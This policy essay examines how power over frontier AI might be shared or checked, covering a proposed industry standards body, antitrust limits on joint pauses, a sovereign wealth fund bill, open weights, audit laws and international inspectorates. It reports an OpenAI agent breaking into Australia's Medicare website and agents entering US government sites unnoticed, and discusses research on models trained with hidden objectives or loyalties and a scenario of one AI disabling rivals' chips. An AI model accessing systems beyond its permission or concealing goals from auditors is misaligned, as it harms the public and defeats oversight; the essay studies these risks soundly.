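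The most ambitious joint project is a standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice, and set qualifications for auditors.

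The model for SAFA is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it, but SAFA would operate independently of the government, at least at first. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to find a consensus in the industry before it got involved. The White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, which stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

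### When safety looks like a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell or fix prices so that they all earn more. AI companies that agreed to delay new models would also be limiting what they sell. Their customers would wait longer for new models and might pay more for old ones. Such an agreement might also save lives, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it mainly served safety or profit.

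Common standards can also keep out newcomers. If every developer of advanced AI had to pay $20 million a year for audits, the bill would be about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. The leading companies might welcome such a rule despite the expense, because it would take a far larger share of their challengers' revenue.

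Meta and Nvidia oppose SAFA, saying it would shield the three largest AI developers from smaller companies, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). Both have their own interests, since Meta is trying to catch up with those three and Nvidia sells more chips when many companies are racing. But developers of open-weight models have a similar worry. The working group doesn't expect SAFA's first evaluations to cover Meta or most of these developers, but their models could come under its standards once they were capable enough, and by then their competitors would have written the rules.

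The people who might run SAFA also show how small this circle is. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's AI testing centre. Both are experts, and there may be few others who know enough to do the job. But SAFA would set the qualifications for organisations like Barnes's, and its standards would apply to Christiano's company. (Not everyone on the list had been approached.)

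A post written on Anthropic's behalf and archived by The Code responds to the charge that the company wants rules that hurt its challengers. It says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leaders and spare smaller companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California safety law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Its preferred form of pacing would restrain only the very best models, not companies that are catching up.

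If the companies really did it that way, pacing would be the opposite of a cartel, because the leaders would give up part of their lead instead of protecting it. It would reduce the danger of one company pulling far ahead. But unless the slowdown applied to challengers as soon as they caught up, it would also produce a closer race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Slowing the challengers at that point would, however, help the leaders stay level with them. So it matters a lot who sets the threshold, and under SAFA that would be a body the leaders founded.

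Amodei says in his November essay that competition can spread good safety practices, somewhat like Adam Smith's invisible hand. Smith also warned that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a conspiracy against the public. That warning is relevant to the Accord, which commits the six companies to meet regularly.

### What the law lets rivals agree on

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act limits cooperation between competitors by banning agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal without considering any justification, including price-fixing and, normally, agreements to limit output.

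Felstead, who studies competition law at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output. The risk depends on how the companies arrange it:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Assurance that rivals will pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Little |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Medium | Some |
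| The companies formally agree to pause together | High | More |
| A law requires them all to pause | Very low | Depends on enforcement |

Companies that want to trust one another need firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a prosecutor would use these same measures to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

AI companies that cooperate for the sake of safety might still violate antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for people. A judge might see AI differently, because a disaster could harm millions of people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would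 have to advise it without knowing how a judge would rule. If they mistakenly approved the cooperation, customers could sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Companies have more freedom to work together on safety research. They could share a method for detecting deceptive models, for example, without agreeing to sell less. But the law on such research isn't entirely clear. Lawfare published a proposal for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors.

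Some existing promises could also raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this promise and reports that AI companies worry about antitrust scrutiny if they work together. OpenAI made the promise alone, but the promise would be hard to keep without an agreement with a competitor, which could draw that scrutiny.

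Felstead thinks the AI industry's concentration is a good reason to enforce competition law. He wants only a narrow exception, with conditions that prevent companies from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could avoid the conflict with competition law by requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because companies that stop to comply with a law aren't conspiring.

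### Altman's three endings

Cooperation could also go so far that no competitors remain. Altman had warned about concentrated power for months before discussing this possibility with his staff. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that people frightened of losing control of AI might decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, took this as a dig at Amodei.

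In his 14 September post, Altman wrote that it could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". He thought there was only a narrow path between that danger and losing control of AI, according to Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

In October Sam Altman described three possible endings to the AI race. According to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência*, The Information first reported this on 19 October, relying on people familiar with an internal conversation. Infobae says the conversation took place at a staff meeting in the week of 13 October. Some accounts, such as Antena 3's, which relies on the website Moneywise, instead say he described the endings in a memo. OpenAI has not published his remarks, so the details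 are second-hand.

One possible outcome was a global authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the use of computing power. Another was a merger of the leading developers into a single organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman called the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis.

Altman called the remaining possibility the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In this scenario, a single company is the first to build AI that improves itself, and becomes powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs as an example of what a responsible group might need to be able to do to stop reckless ones. Altman included the scenario for completeness and said of it, "Obviously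 I think that one's terrible."

A merged laboratory would end the race, but also competition. HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* points out that putting the best models, researchers and computers in one organisation creates a new problem of concentrated power. By the earlier calculation of the risk that a leader seizes power, merging three companies under one leader would make everyone safer if rivals can't block one another, but less safe if each rival can block half of all attempts. The comparison with CERN is also too favourable, because CERN publishes its discoveries, while a laboratory with the world's most dangerous AI would have good reasons to keep its discoveries secret.

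Altman seemed to prefer the global authority. It would concentrate less power, because inspectors who can stop a model but don't own one would be less able to seize power. However, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into data centres that they consider vital to national security. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which outcome to support. Meanwhile, Altman has reportedly told his staff that the company can't risk falling behind its competitors.

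### Should anyone believe them?

Altman and Amodei warn about a race in which their own companies compete, and both can gain from the warnings. A chief executive who says his product could take over the internet is also telling investors that it is very powerful. Amodei published his September essay about two months before Anthropic's record share sale, and Alberto notes that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. Quartz had already called an essay he published in January "a positioning statement".

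The companies' conduct is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI wants to help write the whole industry's rules for reporting incidents. Görgen reports that the company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. It didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, it published its own proposal for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that left out the break-in.

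Amodei says that by leading the industry, Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this also pulls them into a faster race to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the safer practices are worth the faster race.

Others think the suspicion of Amodei's motives goes too far. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, sees Amodei as someone unusually close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Alberto takes Amodei's worries at face value because readers can find flaws in the plan without deciding whether he is sincere.

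A self-interested warning can still be true. If Altman would warn about concentrated power whether or not the danger was real, his warning isn't evidence either way. People can judge the risk of AI escaping control without relying on his word. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into US government websites without OpenAI noticing. More than 1,000 employees asked for a way to slow down, although many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

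Motives matter more when a company proposes a remedy. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic mainly inconvenience Anthropic, so its offer to admit them is fairly convincing. If three companies design a standards body that decides which of their competitors need testing, that body deserves much more suspicion, even if the companies are right about the danger.

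## What would spread control over AI more widely?

A standards body designed by three leading companies would leave those companies supervising themselves. Other remedies would give some of their power to competitors, governments or the public, and each addresses a different problem. Splitting up Google would create another competitor but wouldn't stop a president from using AI to rule, and a ban on AI-assisted coups wouldn't lower the price of chips.

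### Breaking up companies and alliances

Antitrust law deals mainly with concentrated markets. Courts can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts and split up companies. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets them stop a company from buying part of a competitor if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Section 8 of the act generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. These rules are relevant to the AI industry, where Google owns part of Anthropic.

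In the Little Tech Association's poll, 68 percent of Americans supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies and 3 percent opposed it, according to Axios. Sixty-seven percent wanted stronger laws.

The US Justice Department has tried to undo one of these alliances. After winning a case over Google's monopoly in search, it asked the court in November 2024 to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected, and the department dropped the request in March 2025. Such investments have also kept competitors in business, so one option is to let Google invest but forbid it from voting its shares, seeing Anthropic's plans or demanding exclusive contracts.

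Splitting a company also doesn't change who controls the resulting companies. If Meta became two companies, its shareholders would normally get the same kind of shares in both, so Zuckerberg would have about 60 percent of the votes in each. Rockefeller kept his stake in the companies that came out of Standard Oil and grew richer as their share prices rose.

### Giving the models away

Open-weight release also limits a developer's market power, since the developer can't raise the price of a published model or cut off a customer it dislikes. This gives newspapers and opposition parties some protection, because they can run an AI system that nobody else can switch off.

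Open weights offer limited protection because someone who downloads a model gets its abilities but not the chips to run a million copies. They do little against a company whose advantage is the size of its AI workforce. The protection also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. Many of the best open models come from China, and in July 2026 the Little Tech Association urged the US government not to ban access to them.

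The main objection to open weights is that criminals and terrorists can use them too. Users can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 48 percent of Americans were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, and 51 percent about AI attacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure.

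Defenders of open weights can reply that a company could keep a model closed for six months while others use it to find and repair security flaws, so that publishing it would then do less damage. This delay works fairly well against hacking, since most software can be repaired, but badly against pathogens, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed in six months.

### Public computers

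Governments could also buy compute and let universities, small companies and public bodies use it.

The US National Science Foundation has run a small pilot of such a scheme since 2024. California's SB 53, the safety law that Anthropic supported, told officials to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but building it depends on the legislature finding the money. The European Commission has proposed several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would have 500,000 chips, or 2.5 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI thinks chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. (The share would be larger if the chips were much better than an H100, but the world's total has grown since then too.)

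A public computing cluster of a few thousand chips can't produce a rival to OpenAI, and much of the money would go to Nvidia. Politicians would also have to choose who gets to use it. But testing a frontier model doesn't require training one, so universities could use the cluster to check what companies claim about their models, provided the companies gave them access.

### Half of every AI company

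Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. They would pay a tax in stock rather than cash. (The Supreme Court has accepted odder payments. According to the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, who proposed such a tax before Sanders did, it let Maryland collect one in oyster shells in 1929.)

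To give the government a half stake, the companies would have to issue new shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the government, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains. Existing investors would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares, vote them and choose directors for the companies' boards. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years, could own no stock in the companies, and would have to publish their votes. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at shareholders'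 expense.

The bill would also force companies to separate AI from their other businesses within 90 days. The two could not share directors or executives, according to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Musk, for example, could no longer run both SpaceX's rocket business and xAI. As Leddy describes them, though, these rules cover ties between AI companies and other businesses, and wouldn't obviously stop one AI company from owning part of another.

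### What the stake would do to a founder

Take the founder from the earlier calculation, who holds 13 of a company's 100 shares. His shares have ten votes each and the other 87 have one, so he has 130 of 217 votes. Sanders's bill requires the government to get half of every class of shares. It would therefore receive 13 ten-vote shares and 87 one-vote shares, which also carry 217 votes. The founder's part of the total would fall to:

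130 ÷ (217 + 217) ≈ 30 percent

The table compares this with two weaker versions, in which the fund still owns half of the company but gets either ordinary shares with one vote each or shares with no votes.

| | Founder | Other investors | Public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes today | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Votes if the fund gets half of each class | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Votes if it gets one-vote shares | 41% | 27% | 32% |
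| Votes if it gets non-voting shares | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Dividends today | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Dividends in all three versions | 6.5% | 43.5% | 50% |

Under the bill, the founder would lose his majority, but the fund wouldn't quite gain one. The fund could block any proposal that needs a majority of the votes, but it would need at least one vote from another shareholder to pass its own. If the fund's shares carried only one vote each, it could still defeat the founder by winning over most of the other investors.

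Non-voting shares would change only who gets the money. The founder would still choose the directors, who decide whether to release a model. The directors also decide whether to pay a dividend, so a fund without votes couldn't make them pay one.

At Anthropic, the co-founders' power rests on one special share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power on another. Read literally, the bill would create a duplicate of each share for the government. The co-founders would lose their majority, but the trust might also need the commission's agreement to elect the four directors it now elects alone. That requirement would weaken one of the few bodies that can already dismiss a chief executive, even though the bill is meant to give the public a check on AI companies.

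### Smaller gifts

In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a much milder option, giving the government 5 percent of its shares if other AI companies did the same (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The plan was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to produce non-voting shares or a claim on revenue, and point out that this president or the next could cancel them.

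In October Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a "public benefit fund". The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose 50 percent above a baseline. But Anthropic would own the fund, so the public would get no voting rights from it.

Musk replied that companies should give shares directly to people, and promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America". That would be about 73 million shares, worth $10.7 billion. If each carried one vote, the children would together have far fewer votes than the roughly 13 billion Musk has from his restricted shares alone.

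A government can influence a company without shareholder votes, though. In August 2025 the US government took a passive stake of nearly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, without board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Days earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign, and Trump says he then suggested the deal to him. Trump's influence came from being president, and the government's shares gave the public no part in it.

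### Would the fund pay?

Sanders's office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and promises payments of more than $1,000 a person (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill sets the payout at 5 percent a year:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans

The money is supposed to come from dividends, because Sanders says the fund could not sell its shares. But the fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. Nvidia, at its latest quarterly rate, earns about $260 billion a year. Many AI companies make no profit, which Sanders acknowledged to reporters, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The $1,000 therefore seems to depend on future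 profits that may not come. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest raising cash by regularly selling shares or borrowing against them.

### Do Americans want it?

Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the proposal on 18 and 19 June. It told half of them that "a Senator" had proposed moving 50 percent of AI companies' stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69 percent supported this. It told the other half that the senator was Sanders, and 64 percent supported it. The gap is about as large as the margin of error for such a comparison, so it could be due to chance. When Sanders wasn't named, 82 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 59 percent of Republicans supported the idea, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Republican support was 48 percent when he was named.

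These figures probably overstate the support. People couldn't answer that they were unsure, an option that 33 to 56 percent chose when other questions in the same survey offered it. Only 21 percent strongly supported the unnamed senator's plan. The question also left out the commission, the board seats and the loss to existing shareholders, some of whom are pension savers. The answers show that Americans like the idea of sharing in AI's profits, but they are weaker evidence of whether Americans want seven presidential appointees voting on how to run OpenAI.

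### A new place to seize power

American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the bill would put the government on every AI company's board. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the commission's directors would have the same goals at every company, and the ban seems hard to enforce. Suppliers might also come to care more about their standing with the White House than about their products.

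This objection is more serious for power over society than for competition. Today a president who wanted to control American AI would have to win over or coerce several companies. Under the bill, he would need four commissioners, who would control half the votes in each company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the commission would be bipartisan and independent, like the Federal Reserve, and that the alternative is private deals between Trump and chief executives. The bill would let a president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but Trump has dismissed members of other commissions who were similarly protected.

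Their point about the alternative is strong, because the government is buying into companies anyway. It has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term without a vote in Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has also considered taking a stake in Nvidia. Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told CBS News that a referee who owns part of a team can't be neutral. A commission with published votes would be a better owner than a president acting alone, but DeHaven's objection applies to both.

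Owning shares would also give the government a reason to rescue a failing AI company with public money, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns. Sanders's bill bans using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other public money.

The $200 million threshold is a simpler flaw. A start-up whose AI sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would have to give up half of its equity. Many start-ups near the threshold would stop growing or sell themselves to a larger company that had already paid the tax. A tax that rose gradually with AI sales would avoid this.

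The bill has one sponsor and, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), hasn't moved beyond the Senate Finance Committee. It will expire with the current Congress in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Even if the new Democratic Congress passed it, Trump, who prefers voluntary deals, could veto it.

### Laws that let outsiders look in

Audit and whistleblower laws weaken a chief executive's control over a firm by making it harder to keep dangerous decisions secret, though they don't transfer ownership.

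California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing certain employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits. The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure as in Sanders's bill. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test these models itself and fine their developers.

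California can fine an AI company up to $1 million for a violation, which is about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes. The European Union can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But in Verasight's poll, 89 percent wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 81 percent wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous one.

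A less obvious weakness of these laws is that they mostly cover accidents and weapons. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in a single incident, through a few listed routes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. An engineer who reported that her company's model secretly favoured its chief executive might not be reporting a catastrophic risk, in which case she would be protected only if another law applied. Legislators could easily fix this by adding hidden loyalties to the list.

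### AI that refuses

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might disobey a would-be dictator, one remedy is to build AI that would also refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against using AI to seize power and to train their systems to follow those rules. Their proposed rules cover military and hacking abilities, AI research, and general work on strategy.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by fair methods, whether courts, elections or the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution includes helping with the most extreme seizures of power among the few things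 Claude must never do.

People disagree about what is legitimate, so a model that refuses a president or a court during a dispute between them takes a side. A model that refused too readily could also stop a lawful government from acting in an emergency. Anthropic bans only flagrant cases absolutely and leaves the rest to Claude's judgement, much as armies do with soldiers. But unlike soldiers, who each decide for themselves, a million copies of Claude would probably all make the same mistake.

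The rule also depends on Anthropic, which wrote the constitution and can change it. Anthropic says the constitution covers its widely sold general models, but that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The customers most able to stage a coup, such as armies, are also the most likely to want a specialised model.

### Who checks the AI?

A published rule is no use if the model has a hidden loyalty, so someone has to check for one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether this is possible by training a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenging four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could talk to the model but couldn't examine its inner workings or training data.

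One small contest can't give a reliable success rate, and the teams knew there was something to find. Someone who planted a real loyalty in a model would also try harder to hide it. But the result suggests that access matters a great deal, and most outsiders have only the kind of access that wasn't enough in the contest.

Inspectors must also know that the model they examined is the one an army later uses. They could record a fingerprint, a short code calculated from all of the model's numbers that changes if anyone alters even one of them. The army could then calculate the code for its own copy and check that the two match. This check would reveal a swapped model but not a loyalty that the inspectors had missed.

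Nobody independent does all of this today. Company staff have the access but work for the person they might need to expose, and government inspectors work for the president, who might be the beneficiary. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several groups to have access to the strongest systems, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one provider. If Congress and the courts had models as good as the president's, they could use them to check his models. Buying from several providers would also make it less likely that one hidden loyalty affects all critical work.

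Giving more people access to a model creates more chances for theft. But Congress could use the model through a monitored connection, much as ordinary customers do, without holding a copy. This would work only if neither the president nor the company could cut the connection.

Buying from several providers would also make it easier for a disloyal president to find one willing to comply, much as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused its terms. Common rules against obeying illegitimate orders would help, if every provider actually trained its models to refuse them.

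### An inspectorate or a shared laboratory

The case for an international body is that national laws can't stop a government from using AI against other countries, or against its own people once it controls the courts. Altman described two models to his staff, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a joint laboratory like CERN, but neither exists for AI as of late 2026.

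An AI inspectorate would count chips, visit data centres and check that nobody was training a forbidden model. The IAEA's record shows what such a body could and couldn't do. Its inspectors failed to discover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards gained wider powers. North Korea expelled them, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United States and China most need inspecting for AI, and as recognised nuclear powers they have never had to accept full inspections of their weapons programmes.

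Supporters can reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that one company in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips it produces. Inspectors would still struggle to track a stolen model, because it fits on a few hard drives.

The members of a joint laboratory would have to share control of what it built. At CERN each member state has one vote, however much it pays. The United States would be unlikely to accept equal votes with much smaller countries over technology that its own companies had developed. If it held a majority of the votes instead, it would control the laboratory, and the other members would take part without sharing that control.

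### Spread it out or lock it up?

Many of these remedies conflict with one another. A public fund would make one owner the largest shareholder in companies that antitrust law is meant to keep separate. Breaking up a leading developer would add a competitor to the race to build advanced AI. The deepest conflict is over how widely to share powerful AI, since sharing it makes misuse more likely and restricting access makes tyranny more likely.

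The earlier calculation of the risk that a leader seizes power can also include misuse. Suppose again that each holder of the strongest AI has a 10 percent chance of trying to take over, and that each rival has a 50 percent chance of stopping the attempt. Suppose also that each holder has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe some other way, such as by letting terrorists steal the model.

| Holders | Someone seizes power | Catastrophic misuse | At least one of these |
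|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| 6 | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 63% | 63% |

With these made-up numbers, six holders are safest. If misuse were ten times less likely, the safest number would rise only to ten, because ten holders would already block nearly every seizure of power and adding more would mainly increase the risk of misuse. If rivals couldn't block one another at all, a single holder would be safest. So the calculation supports neither open weights for the most dangerous models nor a monopoly, unless someone is very sure about one of the risks.

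It also treats everyone with access alike, whereas real rules could give different groups different kinds of access. Millions of people could use a model through a connection that blocks dangerous requests, a few organisations could hold copies, and a separate group could inspect them. Users would get most of the benefits, but the holders could cut them off, so users would need a legal right to access.

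Publishing the weights looks better than restricting access for models that are only moderately dangerous, because the harm is limited and competition increases. But it is hard to tell which models those are before release, and nobody can take back a published model. Legislators can repeal a law that restricts access, but only while they still have power over whoever was allowed to keep access.
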